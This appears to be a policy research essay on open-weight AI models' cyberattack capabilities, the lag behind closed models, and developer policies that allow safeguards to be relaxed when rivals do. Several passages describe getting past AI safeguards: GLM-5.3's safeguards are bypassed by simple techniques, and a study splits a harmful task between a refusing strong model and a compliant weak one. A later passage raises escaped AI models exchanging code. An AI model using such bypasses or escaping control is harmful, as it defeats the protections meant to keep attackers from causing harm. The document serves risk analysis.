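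Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. AISLE asked the small models to describe how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but not to build and run an exploit. Several gave plausible outlines. Fort acknowledges that the tests don't show that open models can discover and exploit such a flaw on their own.

### Testing whole attacks

Three months later, in July 2026, government evaluators at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested more of the process when they examined Kimi K3, which was about to become the strongest open-weight model for hacking. They told each model about 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and asked it to build exploits for them (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

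| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for progress towards exploits | 24% | 32% | – |
| Exploits that took full control | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed | – | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |

The exploit test gave models a known flaw to attack, whereas AISLE's test measured whether they could recognise one. K3 never gained full control, while the best US models did so about half the time. In April, open-weight models could recognise some of the flaws described in Anthropic's announcement, but even in July the best of them was far behind the best US models at turning flaws into working attacks. This supports Anthropic's view that releasing Mythos Preview openly would have added substantially to what attackers could do.

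The evaluators had disabled the US models' safeguards, so the last column shows what those models could do, not what an attacker with an ordinary account could get from them. The network attack was also easier than a real one because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a planted route through the network. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

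These evaluations had no human participants, so they measured what a model can do alone once given a target. This is a reasonable guide to what an unskilled attacker could do, but a skilled attacker who corrects the model's mistakes might get much further, including with K3.

### After the head start

By September, attackers could download a model with some of the abilities Anthropic had withheld. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of that model, Z.AI's new open-weight GLM-5.3. In one comparison, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

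Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so it has an interest in presenting the release as dangerous. But CAISI also assessed GLM-5.3 and judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

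Judging by GLM-5.3's arrival, the restriction kept this level of exploit-building away from people without access to Mythos Preview for about five months, unless they had another source. During that time, Glasswing participants found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The benefit depends on how many of those flaws the software makers repaired, and how many users installed the repairs, before attackers had a comparable model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, makers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found.

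Epoch AI counted the serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, although other models and greater effort may account for part of the increase. These figures count discoveries, many of them by defenders, so they don't show that attacks increased at the same rate.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of public attributions is evidence against an immediate wave of obvious attacks, but weaker evidence against quieter ones, because victims may take weeks or months to notice an intrusion and may never learn which model the intruder used.

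Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long term, as earlier automated flaw-finding tools did, but they think attackers could have the advantage during the transition. One reason, given in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, is that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while defenders have to guard against all of them. Repairs also take time to reach users, and Mythos Preview could produce exploits for flaws that were already public but not yet widely repaired. A model that finds flaws equally well for both sides can therefore still help attackers more where updates are slow.

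### What filtering changed in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot instead published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro after filtering its training data. The company had noticed that the model became better at exploiting flaws as training continued. Maier explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in *reinforcement learning*, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

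Filtering doubled the share of Moonshot's exploit tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, so the release looks restrained next to the unfiltered version. But its predecessor, K3, failed two-thirds of the tasks, so the release looks like a large advance over that model.

Since the cyber baseline is largely a price, it helps to convert the scores on Moonshot's test into attempts. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, a model that solves a share $S$ of tasks within three attempts would succeed on any one attempt with probability

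$$p = 1 - (1 - S)^{1/3},$$

and would need $1/p$ attempts on average for each success.

| Model | Solved within three attempts | Chance per attempt | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | 54% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 48% | 2.1 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | 43% | 2.4 |
| K3 | 33.3% | 13% | 7.9 |

By this rough calculation, filtering increased the number of attempts needed per success by about 28%. An attacker who switched from K3 to the released model would need about 70% fewer attempts. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and K3 may be unable to solve some of them no matter how often it tries, so the true gap between the two models could be larger.

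An attacker might also regain some of what filtering removed by fine-tuning the model on security material, much of which is public. The fine-tuning study of gpt-oss suggests that this could be difficult, since extra training barely improved that model's hacking.

On Moonshot's test, the release added nothing for an attacker who already had V4.1-Flash, which was slightly better at writing exploits. But writing an exploit is only one part of an attack. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on simulated networks with stronger defences than those in the earlier evaluation. On three of these networks, K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. AISI called K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the hardest network. The release therefore probably did extend what attackers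 could do with open weights in long attacks against a whole network.

The comparison with Mythos 5 also understates the difference for attackers. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled, but tested K3.1 Pro as Moonshot supplied it. K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and each successful run cost about $42. To get similar help from Mythos 5, an attacker would have to get past Anthropic's safeguards and could lose their account at any time.

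Defenders can run K3.1 Pro as cheaply as attackers can, which supports Moonshot's argument that open weights help organisations check old software. But an attacker can start using the model the day it is released, while a defender has to find the flaw, fix it and get the fix installed on every affected machine.

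## How fast does the baseline move as capabilities spread?

In April 2026, attackers could not download any model that built exploits as well as Claude Mythos Preview. By September they had GLM-5.3, which came close on at least one test. A developer therefore needs to know both what attackers can do today and how soon they would get its model's capabilities from someone else. The *capability lag* is the time between when a capability first appears in any model and when it appears in one that attackers can freely use. In 2026, estimates of this lag for the leading open-weight models ranged from about two to ten months, depending mostly on the test.

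### How capabilities spread

Other developers can build an equally capable model on their own, which is easier once a rival has shown that an approach works. Nathan Lambert gives two examples in *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, published in his newsletter Interconnects. DeepSeek produced R1 by switching very quickly to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Moonshot built Kimi K3 by scaling up known methods.

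Training also gets cheaper. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes the rising cost of building the world's best model from the quickly falling cost of matching a fixed level of ability. Someone who wants help attacking a power grid needs only a fixed level of ability. Running a model of a given ability gets easier too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

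A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called *distillation*. Developers of open models can therefore progress faster by using a closed model's answers, even if its weights stay secret. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it switched users whose requests looked like distillation to a weaker model without telling them, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Researchers objected, and Anthropic made the switch visible. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributes to open models' progress. Lambert thinks it helps them keep pace on benchmarks, though perhaps not by much.

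If a developer publishes a training method, every rival gets it at once. DeepSeek, for example, released R1's weights along with a paper on how it trained the model. New methods can also improve models that people have already downloaded. Toner worries that someone will find a technique that suddenly makes models in circulation much better at hacking, which would raise the baseline without any new model release.

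Finally, weights can leak or be stolen. In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a copy online. A thief who keeps the weights private has no lag, while everyone else waits as long as before. Published estimates of the lag exclude such thefts because they cover only models whose weights are public.

### Measuring the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the release of its weights and the earlier release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. By this measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.

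Attackers waited 64 days for a model they could download with K3.1 Pro's level of ability. On 3 December, 29 days after Moonshot published its weights, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the best ability attackers could download was by then 93 days old. Neither figure shows how long they will wait for a downloadable model at the level of Claude Fable 5.2, which led the index with 368 points to K3.1 Pro's 337.

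Epoch AI averages the lag over time instead. For every day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test favors open models, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of the statistical resamples, which is easier when scores are noisier. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

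CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It estimates each model's ability $\theta$ and each task's difficulty $\delta$ together, assuming that the chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}.$$

CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, where 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

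Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, in hours of human work, and finds that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. At that rate, the leading closed models can handle tasks about $2^{4.4/5.5} = 1.74$ times as long as the leading open models can. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but its estimate of the lag is close to Epoch's.

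### Why the estimates differ

Evaluators have estimated quite different lags for the same model, GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published on 16 June 2026. The table draws on CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and yaroslavvb's chart in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

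| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed models it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI's own coding results | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Hacking tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| All subjects (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

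The developer's own estimate of the lag is the shortest. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below Opus 4.6, an older model than the two Z.AI had named. Similarly, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but eight months behind on a set of tests that CAISI had committed to in advance.

Developers can tune models to public benchmarks, and the questions may end up in training data. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were about four to six months behind on the nine public ones and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Epoch gives the same problem as a reason its own estimate of the lag may be too low. An attacker's target is more like a private benchmark, since nobody trained the model on it. The longer lags are therefore probably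 the better guide.

It also matters whether models are compared by their best or typical results. Kimi K3 succeeded once in the simulated network attack described earlier, which put it alongside the four publicly released closed models that UK AISI and CAISI had already seen finish it. On average, though, it was far behind the leading models. Which measure is fairer depends on how many attempts an attacker can make unnoticed.

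It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch's general figure rose slightly, from three months in the period up to October 2025 to four in early 2026. The trend is unclear partly because a single release can suddenly change the result. On yaroslavvb's chart, the lag was longest, at 9.8 months, when DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024, while the forum post found it shortest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 a month later.

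Extrapolating the trend has not worked well so far. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a line to the shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis index and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on a related index from Artificial Analysis.

### Dangerous capabilities

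For misuse, the lag in dangerous skills matters more than the lag in general ability. Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports Epoch's October 2026 estimate for hacking, based on GLM-5.3. The table lists the hacking estimates beside the general ones.

| Source, 2026 | Open-weight models | General lag | Hacking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 4 months |
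| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May, and Barry, October | Leaders from January to May; GLM-5.3 | 4 months | 6–7 months |
| Raschka and AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months | About 5 months |

A model's lag behind the frontier in hacking can be shorter or longer than its lag in general ability. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, while K3.1 Pro was further behind in hacking. This may be partly because Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training data. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports a longer estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

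An assessor who used the general lag for hacking could therefore be wrong by several months in either direction. After testing K3.1 Pro, AISI concluded that the gap in hacking between open-weight models and the best closed models had broadly held since July. But the best closed models had improved in that time, so open-weight models had too, and attackers could do much more with them than in July.

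None of these estimates covers biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 biology questions, but it measured how readily and in how much detail the model answered and didn't check accuracy. OpenAI's fine-tuning study offers a rough comparison: gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's biology tests less than four months after o3's release. But both models came from the same company, so that gap is weak evidence of how long other developers would need.

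Most of these estimates measure the lag from when a closed model goes on sale. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the true lag is longer than the published one, and defenders who have access to the private models get more time to prepare.

### What earlier access adds

Let a release add $\Delta$ expected successful attacks a year, and let $L$ be the number of months attackers would otherwise wait for an equally capable model. After $L$ months they have the capability either way, so over its whole life the release adds

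$$\Delta \times \frac{L}{12}.$$

A release that leads to 0.5 extra successes a year would add about 0.33 in total if an equivalent appeared eight months later, and 0.5 every year if none ever did.

Since nobody knows $L$ in advance, an assessor should use its average value instead of its most likely one. If there is an 80% chance that a rival publishes in four months and a 20% chance that nobody does for two years, the average wait is eight months and the release adds 0.33. Using the most likely value, four months, would give half of that. Commey's model, in which substitutes arrive at random at a rate $\lambda$, leads to the same rule, because adding up $q\,e^{-\lambda t}$ over all future time gives $q/\lambda$, and $1/\lambda$ is the average wait in years.

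A developer about to publish weights needs to know $L$, how long attackers would otherwise wait for the next open model as good as its own. Published lags are often the wrong value for $L$ because they measure the wait between a closed model and the first open one that matches it. On 3 December, no other open model matched K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index. The nearest American rival, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points to K3.1 Pro's 337. Moonshot had therefore brought that level of general ability forward by at least 29 days. For writing exploits, however, $L$ was zero on Moonshot's own test, because V4.1-Flash already scored higher.

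The lag also depends on which developers release weights. Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier, so if Chinese developers had stopped releasing weights, the lag on 3 December would have been closer to six months than three.

### Where the formula fails

The formula treats the rival's date as fixed, but a release can bring it forward. Other developers can study the new weights, train on the model's answers or hurry to compete. Suppose a rival matches the model four months after its release but would have needed eight months without it. An assessor looking back would use four months and get 0.17 added successes, when the release added 0.33. The release may also help rivals reach the next level of capability sooner. If that level would add 1.5 successes a year and arrives two months early, the release has added another 0.25, which the formula leaves out.

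The forecast rival may also be late. If it takes 14 months instead of eight, the release adds 0.58 successes. Or the rival's developer may never publish its weights. Epoch's data lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through a service, although Alibaba publishes the weights of many other models. If safeguards let attackers get only 40% of the extra help from a closed rival, the release would go on adding 0.3 successes a year after the eighth month, until somebody published an open equivalent.

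Governments can also make a forecast wrong. The Stimson Center reports that in June 2026 the White House put Fable and Mythos under export controls covering all foreign nationals, and that Anthropic pulled both products because it could not easily comply. An assessor who had included those models in the baseline would have had to remove them immediately.

The formula's other weak point is its assumption that harm occurs at a constant rate. A new capability may do the most damage at first, before defenders adjust. According to a report listed by Epoch, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers can close that window by delivering updates faster, but the change takes time.

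In an invented example, attackers who get a model before anyone has prepared for it succeed at a rate of two a year for two months, and then at the usual rate of 0.5 a year. The early surge adds 0.25 extra successes. If defenders had eight months to prepare, the surge might add only 0.05. Releasing the model now would therefore add 0.33 successes from earlier access and 0.20 from the larger surge, or 0.53 in total. The formula gives only 0.33 because it assumes the surge is the same size whenever it comes.

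### Do a few months matter?

If the lag is short, the formula suggests that withholding a model prevents little harm relative to what legitimate users lose. With a two-month lag, withholding the model in the example prevents only 0.08 successes. Trying to stop the spread for good would take far more effort. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* points to the decades of diplomacy, and even military confrontation, that went into nuclear non-proliferation. That effort could at least rely on controlling enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

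Toner agrees that permanent restriction is the wrong goal. The essay responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into AI systems. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Eventually the authorities would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. As matching a given AI capability gets cheaper, controls on it would have to become similarly intrusive and would still become less effective.

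Toner still sees value in delay, because the time before a dangerous capability spreads is an *adaptation buffer*, in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. They could train the operators of critical infrastructure, build AI-based defences into widely used software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued for this kind of preparation to complement controls on the models.

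The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee the capability, which may be before any model has it. If tests give five months' warning before the first closed model has the capability, and an open-weight model follows six months after that, defenders have 11 months. Better forecasting can therefore give them more time, as can delay. Toner counts uplift trials as part of that forecasting.

The benefit of delaying attackers' access to a model depends on what defenders do in the meantime. If organisations can repair 60% of vulnerable systems in four months and 90% in eight, attackers who get the model after four months find 40% still open to attack, and those who get it after eight months find 10%. The extra four months have removed three-quarters of the remaining targets. If nobody repairs anything, the same delay only postpones the attacks.

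Both sides can accept the same estimate of the lag and still disagree about withholding, because they expect different things of defenders. Evidence from Project Glasswing is mixed, since participants found many flaws but repairs started slowly. Toner admits that buffers may prove too short if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive together. If the lag in hacking keeps shrinking, as it did in AISI's tests between 2025 and mid-2026, defenders will have to work faster to get the same benefit.

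### Computing and tools

Lambert also values the delay but doubts that Mythos Preview justified a campaign against open models. His April 2026 Interconnects essay, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, describes the six to 18 months between a closed lab reaching a capability and open models reproducing it as a good balance between safety and openness. He objects to treating that gap as static and to judging all open models by one specific danger. He expected open models to fall further behind in overall ability but stay fairly close in narrow areas such as coding, where developers can learn a lot from public code.

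Lambert predicted that the gap would widen, but at first it narrowed. After Moonshot launched K3 in July, he thought it had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

Lambert also argued that an attacker who downloads a model's weights still needs two things a closed service provides: computing power, and software that lets the model use tools effectively. He guessed that a model the size of Mythos Preview might have eight trillion parameters and need about 100 Nvidia H100 processors, costing around $10,000 a day, though he stressed that these were rough figures. Many more people could download such a model than could run it, so in his view it would make the best attackers more capable without giving every teenager the same abilities.

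That cost applies to someone who rents a whole cluster. Customers of a hosting service share the machines and pay for what they use. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and roughly $85 with either of the Claude models it used for comparison. V4 Pro is the weaker of the two open models, but an attacker with little money might prefer many attempts with it to a few with a better model.

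Computing power is a bigger obstacle for attackers who insist on privacy. A host can watch what its customers do and close their accounts, although not every host will. An attacker who wants to run a model at home may have to wait for a small model to catch up, which took up to a year by Epoch's estimate.

For the earlier-access formula, this means estimating $\Delta$ and $L$ separately for each group of attackers. Those estimates can change after release, for instance if others write better software for the model. Lambert assumed that Mythos Preview's tools included innovations of its own. If someone published comparable tools, every attacker who already had suitable weights could use them immediately.

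## May a developer relax its safeguards because a rival already has?

Once attackers could download GLM-5.3 and easily get past its safeguards, the developer of a similarly capable closed model might have asked why it should keep stricter ones when anyone it turned away could use GLM-5.3 instead. Some developers' policies have allowed them to relax their safeguards in this situation.

### What the policies allow

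Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety policies by October 2025 explicitly or implicitly considered risk relative to competitors' models. Microsoft and Amazon did so only by accounting for other available tools when measuring uplift, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta went further.

**OpenAI** has the most detailed clause, in the section on marginal risk that OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a model with dangerous capabilities at OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" level, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for its own models, on these conditions:

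- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it was new. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But the clause may not last, because OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

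Anthropic has changed its position more than once. Its first policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The Frontier Model Forum notes that Anthropic also promised to stay more cautious than the other developer.

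The policy that took effect in July 2026, and was still current in early December, does not contain that clause. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic now plans to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, whatever other companies do.

Anthropic can still defend a decision by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it relies partly on that argument while AI risk across the industry is high, it must publish what it knows about rivals' capabilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If it relies heavily on the argument, the chief executive can't approve the risk report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

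In the same policy, Anthropic also promises to become stricter in response to rivals. If all competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay its own work until it can. "Highly capable" here means able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research. For other models, Anthropic promises only a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost.

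Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September 2025 but kept a provision for lowering its security levels, which protect model weights from theft. The February version allowed this if comparable, widely available models had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September version allows it if comparable public models "have weaker security". The condition used to require some experience suggesting that the capability was harmless, but now the capability could be very harmful as long as other developers were already failing to protect it.

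Under Meta's 2025 policy, a model reached the critical level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies had models that could each enable the same attack, neither model would meet that definition, because the attack could still happen using the other. Meta would not have needed to relax any safeguards in that case, since its strictest ones would never have applied. Meta rewrote its policy in 2026, so this may not be its current rule.

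### What the law allows

Developers can follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's security commitment exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether developers may also use competitors' models to justify weaker safeguards against misuse.

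California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Its definition of those risks excludes information that a model provides if the public can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). The exclusion can therefore apply to information found in a textbook, but not to information available only from a rival's chatbot. This is the pre-AI baseline described earlier. The exclusion covers only information, so it would not apply to a cyberattack that a model carried out itself.

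### Has anyone used such a clause?

No developer is widely known to have announced that it relaxed its safeguards under one of these clauses. When Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment, it cited a situation in which careful developers pause and others don't. Even that situation "has not yet arisen", according to its July policy.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses both absolute and marginal risk. But Anthropic didn't need the marginal-risk argument for misaligned models, because the report rated that risk as low and the extra requirements apply only when the industry-wide risk is high. OpenAI didn't need its clause to publish gpt-oss either, because it had judged the fine-tuned model to be below its High level.

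The lack of announcements is weak evidence that rivals' behaviour has had no effect. If a company compares itself with rivals when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, as Meta's definition required, it never has to announce an exception.

A company can also rewrite the rule. GovAI recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The current policy doesn't commit to this unconditionally. I think this change concedes more to competition than the clause it replaced, and Anthropic made it before any rival had forced it to. Thezvi expects developers to change a threshold, or find a way around it, whenever a model crosses it and still seems harmless. If so, the wording of an exception matters less than how hard the policy is to change.

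### Is the rival's model as capable and less protected?

The argument for relaxing safeguards requires a developer to establish three claims: the rival's model is as capable, its safeguards are weaker, and attackers would use it instead. If the developer is 80% sure of each, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are true is only 51%.

Developers struggle to judge even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A rival's published results may come from different tests or exaggerate its model's performance, as DeepSeek's results for V4 Pro seem to have done.

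A developer with many competitors is also more likely to find one that seems to justify relaxing. Suppose five rivals have models just below a threshold, and the test wrongly puts a model above it 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five appears to have crossed is

$$1 - 0.9^5 = 41\%.$$

The developer needs only one such result to claim that the situation has changed.

A rival's safeguards are even harder to judge if its model is closed. An outside tester can see whether the model refuses a request, but not whether the company later flags and bans the account. Companies keep some measures secret for security or commercial reasons, and two companies can get equal protection from different methods. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to measure anyone else's reliably.

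Overestimating the rival's capabilities and underestimating its safeguards both make it look harmless for a developer to relax its own, so the two mistakes don't cancel out. A company that would save money by relaxing its safeguards has a reason not to check carefully for either mistake.

Open-weight rivals are much easier to assess. A developer can download the model, test it with the same methods it uses on its own models, and measure how much work it takes to remove the refusals. The developer also can't overlook hidden monitoring, because a downloaded model has none. So the first two claims are most credible when the rival has published its weights. Companies can also give one another access to closed models for testing, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

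### Would attackers use the rival's model instead?

Even an accurate comparison of two models doesn't show which one attackers will use. Williams and colleagues think misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people try to misuse AI for the same crime. Those who use the rival's poorly protected model succeed 5% of the time. The developer's own model is just as capable, but its safeguards keep the success rate to 1%. If all 1,000 knew about the rival's model and could use it, 50 would succeed whatever the developer did.

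Suppose, though, that 400 of the 1,000 attackers have never heard of the rival's model or can't get it to run, and so use the developer's. The other 600 produce 30 successes and these 400 produce four, for a total of 34. If the developer relaxes its safeguards to the rival's level, the total rises to 50, so the developer has added 16 successes even though it has only matched its rival.

The share of attackers who would switch to a rival's model depends on who they are. Users of the reselling platform described earlier didn't need to know about the competitor's more permissive model, because the platform switched for them. A person acting alone may stay with a familiar chatbot. Switching from a closed service to an open-weight model also takes some effort, at least until somebody sells easy access.

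OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. The announcement would let outsiders check its reasoning, but it would also tell attackers that OpenAI's safeguards had become weaker and that a rival had a capable model with even weaker ones. A developer could reduce this problem by first giving the details to a regulator or an outside reviewer, then describing them publicly only in general terms.

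Two models can have the same average score but be good at different things, so an attacker may do better with both than with either alone. Suppose an attack has two stages, and the developer's model succeeds at the first 80% of the time and at the second 20% of the time, while the rival's model does the reverse. An attacker with only one model succeeds 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time. An attacker who uses each model for its better stage succeeds 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. If the developer's safeguards had limited attackers to the rival's model, relaxing them would quadruple the success rate, even though the two models have the same average score.

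A rival's relaxed safeguards can matter even if its model is less capable. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that an attacker can divide a harmful task between a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that doesn't. The strong model does the difficult parts that look innocent on their own, and the weak model does the easy parts that are obviously harmful. The combination succeeded more often than either model alone.

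That finding counts against the claim that a second model adds nothing, but it also weakens the case for some existing safeguards. If an attacker can already get the difficult parts from a well-protected model by asking innocent questions, that model's refusals prevent less than they appear to, and its developer would lose less by relaxing them. A safeguard that checks for patterns across a user's requests is more likely to detect the divided task, so it may be worth keeping even when a simple refusal is not.

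### Harms that grow with use

The argument assumes that an attacker who can't use one model will use another. It doesn't apply to accidents, because people harmed by accident would not have looked for another model to harm them.

Williams and colleagues give the examples of bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and chatbots that worsen a user's delusions. Suppose a developer has 100 million users, and relaxing a safeguard would seriously harm one in a million of them each year, or 100 people. Even if a rival has already relaxed the same safeguard, those 100 people would be harmed in addition to any of the rival's users who are harmed.

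The same is true of the danger that people lose control of an AI system. Two poorly controlled models give two chances for something to go wrong, like the two careless laboratories in the earlier comparison. Williams and colleagues also worry that several escaped models could exchange code or reinforce one another's harmful behaviour, which would make the combined danger greater than the sum of the separate ones. But developers use similar methods, so the risks are not independent. If the methods work, both models may be safe, and if they don't, the first model may do the damage before the second matters. The second model would then add less risk than if the two were independent.

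OpenAI's clause does not exclude such cases, since it applies to every category of severe risk that the framework tracks, including AI that can improve itself. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should be very hard to meet for that category, because a rival's failure to control its model does not make OpenAI's model safer.

### A race to the bottom

If every developer may relax its safeguards when a rival does, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. One company that cuts its safeguards could lead several others to do the same within weeks. Small increases in risk can also add up, as in the five-release example.

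OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival should limit how far safeguards fall. If one company's safeguards stop 50% of misuse attempts, other companies might weaken theirs from 90% to just above 50%, but no further. But this limit fails if companies tend to underestimate one another's safeguards, and they are likely to err in that direction because some safeguards are hidden.

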